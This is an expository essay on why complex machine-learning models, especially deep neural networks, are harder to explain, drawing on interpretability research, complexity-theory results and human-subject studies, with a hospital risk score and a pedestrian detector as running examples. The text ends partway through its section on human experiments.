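# Why complex AI models are harder to explain, and what follows for deep learning in safety-critical use

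## The claim that complex models are harder to explain

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer sets the parameters so that the formula's outputs match a large collection of examples as closely as possible. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes a small model that predicts a person's salary from age and years of schooling. The model multiplies each input by a parameter and adds the results, so anyone who reads the two parameters can see how it works. If the parameter for age is much larger, an extra year of age changes the prediction more than an extra year of schooling.

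Many researchers think that this ease disappears as models become more complex, and that deep neural networks, the models behind today's image recognition and chatbots, are the hardest to explain. This matters in safety-critical use, meaning any use where a model's errors can kill, injure or unlawfully harm people. A regulator or hospital director who cannot learn how a model reaches its outputs must decide on other grounds whether to allow such use.

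A hypothetical hospital computes a risk score from 20 measurements of each patient, such as age, heart rate and blood oxygen, and watches high-scoring patients more closely. A hypothetical vehicle brakes when a neural network detects a pedestrian in images from its cameras. Someone can die if either system misses a case. But a doctor can say what each of the 20 measurements means, whereas a single high-definition colour image consists of about six million numbers, none of which means much by itself.

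### Why reading the parameters is not enough

A neural network consists of many units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by parameters called weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. A network with several layers is called deep.

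People often call such a network a black box. Rudner and Toner think the term is not quite right, because researchers understand the arithmetic and can look up every parameter. But researchers cannot connect those millions or billions of numbers to anything they care about, such as why the network mistook a cat for a dog.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) make the same point in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* by comparing a network's code with the trained network. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and students learn to understand those lines. After training, the network has millions of weights. Its makers can inspect every weight and run any experiment they like, yet Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they grasped how the processing worked. They add that if we understood networks well enough to have a good intermediate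 language for describing them, a programmer could write a powerful network by hand, without training it. A model is opaque in this sense when a person cannot follow how it gets from input to output, even with full access to its parameters.

### Where the claim came from

The best-known early statement of this claim comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, whose *Statistical Modeling* (2001) compares decision trees with random forests. A decision tree is a branching series of questions about the input that ends in a prediction. A random forest is a collection of such trees, perhaps 100, each grown with some randomness, that predicts by majority vote. Breiman had once shown a large tree about delays in criminal trials to a group of Colorado judges, and afterwards overheard one say that the district it identified as slow had indeed been dragging its feet. Nobody could read a forest this way.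 He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

He called this the Occam dilemma: "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." His evidence was that the forest made fewer errors on all ten data sets he compared. On a letter-recognition task the error fell from 12.4% to 3.4%, but on a diabetes data set with eight variables, the sort of data a hospital score uses, it fell only from 25.3% to 24.2%. The dilemma did not much trouble Breiman, who advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin later replied that an equally accurate simple model usually exists. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) summarise and dispute her argument in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*.

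The opposition between accuracy and explainability reached a wider audience through DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals, described an "inherent tension" between the two. According to the call, the logic-based systems of early AI could print a trace of their reasoning, but were expensive to build and failed in messy real conditions. The resulting four-year programme began in May 2017, with eleven teams working to make models more explainable while keeping their performance high. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, illustrate the trade-off with a chart of learning performance against explainability. Deep learning is at the accurate but hard-to-explain end, and decision trees are at the other. They call the chart "notional". It is not based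 on an experiment, and redrawing it from data would first require deciding what to measure on each axis.

### What would count as an explanation

A developer can provide an explanation in two ways. One is to build an interpretable model, which is designed so that a person can follow how it reaches its outputs. The other is to train an opaque model and then use a separate method to explain its behaviour, which is called a post-hoc explanation. For the pedestrian detector, this might be a saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of the image where a change would most affect the output. A post-hoc explanation does not reduce the model's accuracy, but it may not be faithful, meaning that it may not closely match what the model actually computes. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, warns that a developer who tunes explanations to satisfy their audience may, deliberately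 or not, end up with ones that are plausible but misleading.

Explanations can also be local or global. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as the high score of the patient in bed 12, while a global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour over all inputs. Rao (2025) proves in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that local explanations can be much simpler than global ones and still be accurate in the region they cover. A local explanation may be all the patient's doctor needs, but an official who approves the score for every future patient needs to know how the model behaves in general, and even many local explanations may not show that.

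As for what it takes to follow a model directly, Lipton separates three senses of transparency that people tend to run together.

Simulatability, the strictest criterion, requires that a person be able to work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the output in reasonable time. A risk score that is a weighted sum of 20 measurements meets it, because a nurse with a calculator could do the sum. A weighted sum of 10,000 inputs is the same kind of model, but it has too many terms to work through in reasonable time.

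Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have its own intuitive meaning, as when a branch of a decision tree reads "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton cautions that the weights of linear models (those that, like the salary example, add up weighted inputs) can look meaningful but change sign when another input is added. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

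Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model converges to a single solution, but they have no such guarantee for modern deep learning.

According to Lipton, linear models are clearly easier to explain only in the third sense. To match a deep network's accuracy, they often need heavily processed inputs that mean little to anybody, while the network uses raw ones. A compact neural network may also be more transparent than a very deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules. So "harder to explain" and "complex" have no fixed meaning until someone specifies which sense they intend.

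### What "complex" can mean

"Complexity" can refer to at least five different quantities. The table lists their values for two versions of the hospital score. One is a weighted sum of the 20 measurements plus a constant, and the other is a small network with two layers of 40 neurons between input and output.

| Sense of "complex" | What one counts | Weighted sum | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
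| Parameter count | Adjustable numbers | 21 | 2,521 |
| Depth | Layers of weights between input and output | 1 | 3 |
| Operations per prediction | Multiplications for one patient | 20 | 2,440 |
| Interactions | Groups of inputs whose effects depend on one another | None | Possibly any of 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and larger groups |
| Shortest description | Length of the shortest program with the same outputs | At most the 21 numbers and a line of code | Unknown; at most the 2,521 numbers and a few lines |

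A model's size can differ from the amount of computation it needs for each prediction. A decision tree ten questions deep can contain 1,023 questions but use only ten of them for any one patient. Lipton therefore suggests that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the model's size and the other on the computation needed for a prediction. Large language models, by contrast, use the same parameters many times over, as Suzuki and Wang (2026) note in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, so the computation is even larger than the parameter count.

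*Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) defines two inputs as interacting when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. If a fast heartbeat raises the risk score more for a patient with a fever, heart rate and temperature interact, and nobody can state the effect of either alone. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) measures total interaction as the share of the variation in a model's outputs that the separate effects of its inputs cannot account for.

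The last row of the table is the most abstract and turns out to matter most. Mathematicians call the length of the shortest description Kolmogorov complexity. For a function f, Rao writes it as

K(f) = min { |p| : U(p, x) = f(x) for every input x },

where p is a program, |p| its length in bits, and U a general-purpose computer. Switching to a different computer or programming language changes K(f) by no more than a fixed amount, so K(f) belongs to the function itself and hardly at all to the way someone happened to write it down. The drawback is that no general procedure can calculate it. Researchers use stand-ins, such as how far a compression program can shrink a list of the function's outputs.

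This quantity can diverge from all the others. The clearest example is a network whose neurons only multiply and add. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) observes that such a network, however deep, always has an equivalent shallow form. Ten layers of 20 such neurons applied to the hospital's 20 measurements, with one neuron at the end, would have 4,020 weights. Multiplying them out leaves 20 numbers that give exactly the same scores.

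Real networks are not linear, so a second case is more informative. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied a network with seven yes/no inputs, two layers of 40 neurons and one yes/no output. It has 2,001 parameters. Seven yes/no inputs allow only 128 combinations, so a list of 128 answers fully describes any function the network can compute. There are 2^128 such lists, roughly 3 followed by 38 zeros, and the researchers checked that the network can produce almost all of them. They then set the parameters at random, up to ten billion times, and recorded which function came out. Some functions came up repeatedly, which would almost never happen if all functions were equally likely, and all the frequent ones were simple by a compression measure.

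Later work on trained networks, rather than networks with random parameters, supports the same conclusion. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested them on the rest. Starting from more widely scattered weights weakened the bias towards simple functions. Networks with a strong bias did much better when the target function was simple, and typically learned a function even simpler than the target. When the target was very complex, every network did badly.

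So a large network may compute a simple function, but it remains opaque until somebody finds the short description of that function. With seven yes/no inputs, anyone can try all 128 combinations and see what the function is. With 20 yes/no inputs there are over a million combinations, and the hospital's measurements can take more than two values, which adds many more.

### The argument in steps

With these distinctions in place, the case for the claim is easier to state.

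1. A model can do a hard task well only by computing a complex function, one that has no short description.
2. An explanation is useful to a person only if it is short enough for that person to follow.
3. The length a person can follow is fixed, or nearly so, and does not grow with the model.
4. An explanation shorter than the shortest full description of a function must get some of the function's outputs wrong or leave them out.
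5. Therefore, as tasks become harder and models do them well, the part of the models' behaviour that no usable explanation covers grows.

This argument is about the function a network computes, not its number of parameters. It gives no reason to think that a larger network is harder to explain than a smaller one that computes the same function. People who infer opacity from size alone need another premise, which only measurements on networks of different sizes could establish.

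Step 4 is the most secure, since Rao's proof of it takes a few lines. Suppose an explanation's program is shorter than the shortest program for the model's function, and the explanation agrees with the model on every input. Then the explanation's program also computes the model's function, which contradicts the assumption that it is shorter than the shortest program that does so. The result is nearly true by definition, and it is correspondingly weak. It guarantees only that a simpler explanation disagrees with the model on at least one input, which may be a combination of measurements that no patient will ever have.

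Suzuki and Wang prove something closer to the whole argument, for models that assign probabilities to outputs. Leaving out minor terms, their inequality is

average of −log Q(y|x) + average length of a perfect explanation ≥ average of C(y|x).

Here Q(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to the right answer y for input x, so the first term is small when the model is good. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that turns x into y. A perfect explanation lets anyone recompute the model's probabilities, and a good model's probabilities narrow down the right answer enough that a few extra bits identify it. The explanation and those bits together therefore form a program that turns x into y. If every such program is long, either the explanation is long or the model is poor.

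The inequality matters less for the two example systems than Suzuki and Wang's broad conclusions about AI governance suggest. Whether a patient deteriorates is a single bit, and the shortest program that outputs it is trivially short, so the inequality rules out nothing. It has consequences for models that write text or generate images, where the right answer may be thousands of bits long. The inequality also covers only perfectly faithful explanations; Suzuki and Wang leave open what happens when an explanation may be slightly wrong.

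That leaves a gap between "some outputs" in step 4 and "grows" in step 5, which an idea from Lillicrap and Kording might fill. Three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, though the game can unfold in 255,168 ways. Nobody has found a compact set of rules for Go, despite centuries of instruction books. They think the rules of Go are heavy-tailed, meaning that after any small number of them, the remaining rules still contain much of what a strong player needs. If the pedestrian detector's function is also heavy-tailed, a one-page summary will miss a great deal. If it is more like tic-tac-toe with a few rare exceptions, the summary may be nearly complete. Experiments are needed to find out which it is.

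Step 1 is an empirical claim too, and Suzuki and Wang treat their own version of it, for text generation, as a hypothesis. The most direct evidence comes from comparing simple and complex models on the same task. Crook and colleagues are suitably careful to say that the trade-off holds for *some* real-world tasks, and they point out that decades of work with hand-made features never reached adequate performance in image recognition and language. This is good evidence about the pedestrian detector but much weaker evidence about a table of 20 measurements, where Breiman's diabetes result suggests that the complex model may gain very little.

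Steps 2 and 3 are claims about people, so only experiments with people can test them. Such experiments could give readers models of increasing size and record when they start to make mistakes. Step 2 also depends on what the explanation is for. A doctor who wants to know about one patient needs only a local explanation, which by Rao's result may stay short while the global explanation becomes too long to understand.

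The argument also leaves out the difficulty of finding an explanation. Even a short explanation may take impossibly long to compute. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) compares kinds of model by how computationally hard it is to answer precise questions about their outputs.

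## Estimating the difficulty: what mathematical proofs show

A doctor who asks why a risk score flagged a patient may want an answer such as "a normal heart rate and temperature would have reversed the alert". Finding that answer usually takes a computer, and for some models no known method is sure to find it in a reasonable time. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, by Pablo Barceló and three colleagues, measures this difficulty. The paper calls its precise questions about outputs explainability queries. To keep the proofs simple, it restricts all inputs and outputs to yes or no, written 1 or 0.

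### Easy and hard problems

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work grows as the problem gets bigger. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A method that takes n³ steps for n inputs needs a million steps for 100 inputs, which a computer can do almost instantly. A method that tries every combination of n yes/no inputs takes 2^n steps, which for 100 inputs is about 1 followed by 30 zeros.

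NP is the class of yes/no problems where a "yes" is quick to check, even if it is hard to find. "Can at most five changes reverse this output?" is in NP because anyone given the changes can check them by running the model once. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A polynomial-time method for any one of them would give polynomial-time methods for all of NP. The standard conjecture, P ≠ NP, is that no such method exists, and the hardness results below depend on it or on similar conjectures.

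Three more complexity classes are relevant here. One is coNP, the class of problems for which a "no" answer can be checked quickly. For example, "Do these three measurements determine the output, whatever the others are?" is in coNP because a single counterexample shows that the answer is no.

The class Σ₂ᵖ (sigma-2-p) lies above both. It contains questions such as "Is there *any* set of three measurements that determines the output?" Someone given the right three measurements still has to check them against every combination of values for the others.

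Finally, #P contains counting problems, such as how many of those combinations lead to a "yes". Researchers believe it is harder still.

### Comparing three kinds of model

Barceló and colleagues define "more interpretable" separately for each query. For a given query, they call decision trees strictly more interpretable than neural networks if answering it for trees is in one complexity class (say, polynomial time), while answering it for networks is at least as hard as every problem in a strictly larger class (say, NP).

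They apply the definition to linear models, neural networks and free binary decision diagrams. A free binary decision diagram is a decision tree whose branches may merge again, and ordinary decision trees are a special case. Several of the queries involve a sufficient reason, a set of input values that determines the output regardless of the other inputs.

| Query about one output | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
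|---|---|---|---|
| What are the fewest changes that reverse it? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many combinations of the rest give a yes? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

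Networks are harder than decision diagrams on all four queries and harder than linear models on three. This is good evidence for the common view that networks are the hardest to explain. We can't rank the two simpler kinds of model from the table, because each is easier than the other on one query. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for an ordinary decision tree, the model Breiman gave an A+ for interpretability. Any ranking therefore depends on the choice of queries, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge.

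Linear models also have an advantage over networks in counting, despite the apparent tie. For linear models, fast methods can approximate the count to any desired accuracy, and can find it exactly if the weights are small whole numbers. Under the usual conjectures, no fast method can do either for networks.

### Why linear models are easy

Suppose a linear model has four yes/no inputs, weights 5, 3, 2 and 1, and a constant of −6. It outputs yes if the score is at least 0. When all four inputs are 1, the score is 5 + 3 + 2 + 1 − 6 = 5, so the output is yes.

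Switching off inputs from the largest weight down finds the fewest changes that reverse the output. Switching off the input of weight 5 lowers the score to 0, which is still a yes. No other single change lowers the score as much, so one change is not enough. Also switching off the input of weight 3 lowers the score to −3 and changes the output to no, so the minimum is two changes.

The same sorted list gives the smallest sufficient reason. With the top inputs held at 1, the worst case is that all the others drop to 0. Holding only the input of weight 5 gives 5 − 6 = −1, so that input alone does not guarantee a yes. Holding the inputs of weights 5 and 3 gives 5 + 3 − 6 = 2, so these two inputs are enough to guarantee a yes whatever the other two are.

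Inputs that start at 0 need only a small adjustment, because changing one to 1 adds its weight instead of removing it. Sorting works for 20 inputs or 20,000, but the result may be too long for anyone to use. A linear model with 10,000 inputs could have a smallest sufficient reason 4,000 inputs long, even though a computer would find it at once. Nothing in the definition refers to a person, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that theirs is the right notion of interpretability.

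### Why networks are hard

In a network, the effect of changing one input can depend on all the others, so no single sorted list is enough. The obvious alternative is to try every combination of changes. With 100 yes/no inputs, there are 79,375,495 ways to change one to five of them. A computer can run a small network that many times in minutes. Allowing up to ten changes raises the number to about 19 trillion.

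These numbers do not prove that the problem is hard. A linear model with 100 inputs has the same 79,375,495 candidates, but sorting makes it possible to skip nearly all of them. A similar shortcut may exist for networks. A proof of hardness has to rule out every shortcut, including those nobody has thought of.

The proof restates a known hard problem as a question about a network. Suppose a town wants to post guards at as few junctions as possible, so that every street has a guard on at least one end. This problem, called vertex cover, is NP-complete. A neuron that computes 1 − x acts as "not", and one that adds n yes/no inputs, subtracts n − 1 and turns negative results into zero acts as "and". These neurons make it easy to build a network with one input per junction that outputs yes only if every street has a guard. With no guards, the output is no. The smallest number of input changes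 that reverses this output is the smallest number of guards the town needs. A fast method for finding that number in any network would therefore also solve vertex cover quickly.

The proof shows only that *some* networks are hard to explain. A network trained to predict which patients will deteriorate may behave far more regularly than this one, which encodes a puzzle about streets. All the other hardness results in this field likewise concern the worst case.

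The proofs also describe how the difficulty grows with size, so they matter less for small models. If the 20 hospital measurements were yes/no values, a computer could find the smallest sufficient reason for any network by testing each set of measurements against every combination of values for the rest. This takes about 3.5 billion runs of the network, which is feasible for one with 2,521 parameters. The same search is infeasible for the six million numbers in an image from the pedestrian detector's cameras.

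### Six layers against 36

The results so far don't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because the queries are already hard for networks with a few layers. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) later proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that finding small sufficient reasons is hard even with only one layer of neurons between input and output.

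Barceló and colleagues used parameterised complexity, the study of where a hard problem's difficulty comes from, to detect an effect of depth. Vertex cover with k guards takes about 2^k steps multiplied by the size of the map, so a huge town is manageable if it needs only a few guards. Finding k people in a crowd who all know one another seems to be harder, because no known method makes the rapid growth in steps depend on k alone. Theorists arrange problems of this harder kind in levels and believe each level is strictly harder than the one below.

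The theorem shows that, for networks with 3t + 3 layers, the fewest-changes query is at least as hard as level t and no harder than level 3t + 7. When t = 1, the networks have 6 layers and the query is at level 10 or below. When t = 11, they have 36 layers and the query is at level 11 or above. So if level 11 is harder than level 10, 36-layer networks are harder to explain than 6-layer ones.

This is the most direct proof that depth makes a network harder to explain, but it is weak. It depends on an unproved conjecture about the levels and covers only networks whose weights have few digits (at most about the logarithm of the number of neurons). The bounds are also too loose to compare 6 layers with 12, and the query is already hard for the 6-layer networks at the lowest level. Like the other results, the proof compares the worst networks of each depth, so a particular 36-layer network may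 well be simpler than a particular 6-layer one.

### Combining simple models

A hospital might hope to improve accuracy without a neural network by using an ensemble, a combination of several simple models that vote. Breiman's random forest is one example. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied the four queries in the table and a fifth, calculating Shapley values, which divide an output among the inputs.

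Finding the fewest changes is NP-complete for a pair of linear models, and checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete, though both are easy for either model alone. Counting and computing Shapley values are already hard for one linear model. According to the paper's summary, two models are enough to make every query hard, but the proof for the smallest sufficient reason uses five.

A second linear model matters so much because two models together can require an exact total. Suppose an alarm goes off only if both models output yes. One model can require the selected weights to add up to at least 1,000,003, and the other can require at most 1,000,003, so the alarm goes off only when the total is exactly 1,000,003. Deciding whether numbers from a list can add up to an exact total is an NP-complete problem called subset sum.

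But subset sum is hard only if the numbers have many digits. With small whole numbers, a computer can solve it by keeping a table of the totals they can add up to. So if a hospital combines two bedside scores that each award a few points per measurement, the combination is still easy to query in these two ways.

For decision trees, by contrast, four of the five queries take polynomial time for any fixed number of trees. The exception, finding the smallest sufficient reason, is hard even for one tree. But polynomial time can still be very long, because it grows roughly as m^k, where k is the number of trees and m is the number of end points in each. Three trees with 100 end points each need about a million steps, while a typical forest of 100 such trees would need about 10^200.

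The queries stay hard for a large forest even if every tree is tiny, so Bassan and colleagues recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. This makes it easier for a computer to search for an explanation, but it may make the model harder for a person to read, since, as Lipton pointed out, a very deep tree can be less transparent than a compact network.

Combining neural networks into a voting ensemble does not change the complexity class of explaining them. A vote among networks is easy to rewrite as one larger network, so the ensemble is as hard to explain as a single network.

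### Every patient, or only realistic ones

The queries so far concern one patient's output. An official who approves the score may instead ask, for example, whether a patient's sex can ever change the output. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) studies global versions of the queries, which cover all inputs, and its results contradict the usual ranking.

Linear models lose their advantage over neural networks on three of the global queries, which have the same complexity class for both. In the four-input example, changing the constant from −6 to −5 makes the output yes when the selected weights add up to at least 5. The input of weight 1 then has no effect, because it could matter only if some of the other weights added up to exactly 4, and 5, 3 and 2 cannot do that. Someone reading the weights would wrongly conclude that this input matters, because its weight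 is not zero. Finding inputs that have no effect again requires solving subset-sum problems in general, and this query is coNP-complete for both linear models and neural networks.

For trees and networks, the global version can even be easier. One patient's output may have an enormous number of minimal sufficient reasons, and finding the smallest means comparing them. But there is only one minimal set of inputs that settles the output for *every* patient. An algorithm can find it by going through the inputs in any order and discarding each one if the rest still settle the output. This takes polynomial time for decision trees. For networks, each check is still hard, but the algorithm needs only one per input.

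So whether a local question is easier than a global one depends on what is asked. A list of the measurements that can ever matter is a global explanation, but it gives the official little information about *how* they matter.

Both versions treat every combination of inputs as possible. A sufficient reason must therefore hold even for a patient whose diastolic blood pressure is higher than the systolic, though no such patient exists. Excluding impossible patients can make explanations shorter and more sensible, but someone has to specify which patients are possible.

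*Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) examines what happens when a second model classifies inputs as realistic or unrealistic. If the second model is a neural network, queries about a decision tree or a linear model become exactly as hard as queries about a neural network, because the explanation now depends on both models. If both models are decision trees, the queries do not move into a higher complexity class. For a linear model, even a linear second model makes the fewest-changes query NP-complete. A hospital that chose a simple score because it was easy to explain would do well to define realistic patients with equally simple rules.

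### Finding circuits

An engineer who wants to know how the pedestrian detector works, not just which pixels it relied on, may look for circuits. A circuit is a small part of a neural network that carries out an identifiable piece of its computation. Adolfi and colleagues studied how hard circuits are to find.

Their main example is the sufficient circuit, a set of neurons that still produces the network's output when all the other neurons are off. Finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete for one input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the circuit must work for all inputs. Limiting the network's depth, its number of inputs and outputs, or the size of its weights doesn't help, and neither does accepting a circuit that is a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest one. The researchers found that related searches are similarly hard, such as finding a small set of neurons whose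 removal changes the output.

Some less ambitious searches are easy, such as finding a circuit that reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron it needs to do so. If we line up 1,000 neurons and switch them off in order from one end, the output is eventually lost, so at some point switching off one more neuron must change the result. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about ten tests. The neurons still on just before that point are sufficient to reproduce the output for that input, but hundreds of them might do nothing.

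Adolfi and colleagues think that existing automated methods, which typically remove one component at a time, mostly find circuits of this weaker kind. That would explain why researchers keep finding circuits that match the network on test inputs but fail elsewhere. This explanation is plausible but theoretical, and it does not settle whether trained networks have some structure that makes good circuits easier to find than the worst case suggests.

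### Explanations with proofs

Work from 2026 gets around some of these barriers, by accepting long computing times or by restricting the model.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for circuits that provably match the full network over a region of inputs, such as every image that differs slightly from a given one. They joined a copy of the circuit to the network, fed both the same input, and used a verifier (a program that proves properties of networks) to show that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount. They tried removing components one at a time, leaving each one out if the proof still succeeded.

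They compared this with the usual approach, which tests the circuit only on sample images.

| Images | Sampled circuits that matched over the whole region | Average size, sampling | Average size, with proof | Average time, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
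| Views from a taxiing aircraft | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Sizes are counted in neurons for the digits and in filters for the rest. A filter is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image. Sampling took less than a second on average, but most of the circuits it found failed somewhere in the region. The proved circuits all held and were only slightly larger. Proving a separate guarantee, which covers changes in the values assigned to the parts outside the circuit, took up to 90 minutes.

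Removing components one at a time can still leave unnecessary ones in place. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, one of three components computes the right answer and the other two cancel each other out. Removing either of those two alone spoils the output, so each looks essential, but removing both leaves a correct circuit with a single component. The researchers identify conditions under which this cannot happen, and a slower method that can find the smallest possible circuit.

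The guarantee is hard to scale because verifying a network is itself a hard problem. These are small networks from the standard tests for verifiers, and nobody could yet provide the same guarantee for a detector that processes high-definition video. But the results show that an NP-complete problem can still have useful solutions for particular networks.

The other approach is to choose a network that is easier to explain. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, studied models that give each input its own small network and add up the results:

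f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

The contribution of heart rate can follow any curve, but it cannot depend on temperature, so the sorting method from the linear model works here too. For each measurement, a verifier calculates how far a small change could push the score towards the opposite output. The method sorts the measurements by that amount, then finds how many it must hold fixed, halving the range each time. With 20 measurements, this search takes about five checks, whereas the number of checks for an ordinary network can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The result is provably the smallest sufficient reason for changes up to a chosen size.

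Bassan and colleagues report that the method is faster than earlier algorithms with a weaker guarantee, and that it gives smaller explanations. The method suits the hospital score well if the measurements affect the score more or less separately, but it is of little use for the pedestrian detector, because a single pixel means almost nothing without its neighbours.

### How short an explanation can be

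Even if finding an explanation took no effort, there would be a limit to how short it could be. Step 4 of the argument above rests on a theorem by Rao, which shows that an explanation shorter than the model's shortest description must disagree with the model on some input.

But even a large gap in length can come with few disagreements. A hospital model with 20 yes/no inputs might follow a one-line rule except on 1,000 of the 1,048,576 possible combinations, scattered at random, where it does the opposite. Listing the exceptions takes about 11,500 bits, so the model is far more complex than the rule, yet the rule is wrong on fewer than one combination in a thousand. The theorem does not account for how often those combinations occur in real patients. If they never occur, the rule is a perfect explanation for practical purposes, but if they include the most common kind of patient, it is dangerous.

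Rao states that for almost all functions chosen at random, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of outputs is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This is too strong. An explanation could list three-quarters of the table and guess "yes" for the rest, which would make it wrong on about half of the remaining quarter, or one-eighth of all inputs. Rao's method of proof does work for explanations shorter than about 18% of the table, so random functions are still hard to summarise. But trained networks are not random functions, and the experiments by Mingard and colleagues suggest that they tend strongly towards simple ones.

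For the same reason, a network with a billion parameters does not necessarily need a huge explanation. Rao's estimates for networks, trees and linear models are upper limits, obtained by writing out the parameters. A later theorem depends on these estimates being lower limits too, so its conclusion that the error must grow with the model's size does not follow.

The claim that explanations grow exponentially with the number of inputs has a similar problem, because it is based on only one way of writing an explanation. Rao divides the space of inputs into small boxes and lists the output for each. Twenty measurements with ten steps each give 10^20 boxes, but a weighted sum of the same measurements needs only 21 numbers, 20 weights and a constant.

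The theorem does not always apply to local explanations, because they only have to agree with the model near one input. The small hospital network from the earlier comparison has 2,521 parameters. If its neurons turn negative sums into zero, then almost any patient's data lies in a region where no neuron switches on or off. Within that region, the network is exactly a weighted sum, which 21 numbers fully describe. However, the region may be tiny.

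Rao's proof about local explanations has the same weakness. It works for a region so small that the output barely changes, where the explanation can be a single constant, such as "patients very like this one get a score of about 0.7." For larger regions, the proof relies on a short program that returns the right value in each part of the region, but it does not account for the space needed to store those values. So local explanations can be short, but the proof does not show that they can be both short and informative.

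### The claim that regulation must fail

Rao derives a "regulatory impossibility" result from these theorems, which states that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible explanation error. Regulators would have to limit what models can do, tolerate some error, or give up on explanations that people can follow.

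The proof rests on the assumption that unrestricted capabilities mean models of unlimited complexity. Any explanation short enough for a person must then be wrong somewhere. The proof also includes the claim that this error becomes significant as the gap in complexity between model and explanation grows, but the bound given for the error does not grow with the gap. The bound is the smallest possible difference between two outputs, which is one percentage point for a risk score reported in whole percentages and zero for a score that can take any value.

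The narrower conclusion that remains is that a regulator cannot demand, for every possible model, an explanation that is both short and exactly right on every possible input. A regulator who accepts an explanation that is right for 99.9% of actual patients, or who asks only about the decision in front of the doctor, may be asking for something achievable. Rao's practical advice is consistent with this conclusion and is a better guide than the theorem. A rule should state the purpose of the explanation, the inputs it must cover, how long it may be and how much error is acceptable.

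The permitted length is the hardest of these to set. Rao's proof uses the symbol k_human for the complexity, in bits, of the most complex explanation a person can follow, but doesn't give it a value. Bits may not be the right unit either, because a doctor could probably understand a weighted sum of 20 familiar measurements more easily than an equally long list of unrelated exceptions.

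## How much complexity people can follow

Nobody has measured Rao's k_human, but in several experiments researchers have given people models of different sizes and recorded their mistakes and how long they took. These experiments are the best evidence on steps 2 and 3 of the argument.

### Working through a model by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues paid 1,000 people online to each work through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with a handful of neurons. A logistic regression is a weighted sum that a fixed formula turns into a probability, so it closely resembles the hospital's simple score. The models had two to five inputs, with meaningless names so that nobody could guess the answers from prior knowledge.

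Participants first computed each model's yes/no output for a given input by following the branches of the tree or filling in a worksheet of multiplications and additions. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new output. Participants could see their earlier work but had no worksheet for redoing it, so they needed some sense of what determined the output.

The researchers analysed the answers of 930 people, who had passed a simple addition check and said they had tried their best.

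| Model | Computed the output correctly | Predicted the output after the change | Got both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Guessing would get each task right about 50% of the time and both right about 25% of the time. After the change, answers for the networks were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, even though these networks were tiny compared with even the hospital's 2,521-parameter network.

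More surprisingly, over a third of people got the output of logistic regression wrong, even with at most five inputs. Arithmetic was probably part of the difficulty, because the worksheet ended by raising 2.7 to a power. The researchers also suspect that some people did not understand the task. In a hospital, a computer would do the arithmetic, so the second task is closer to what a doctor needs.

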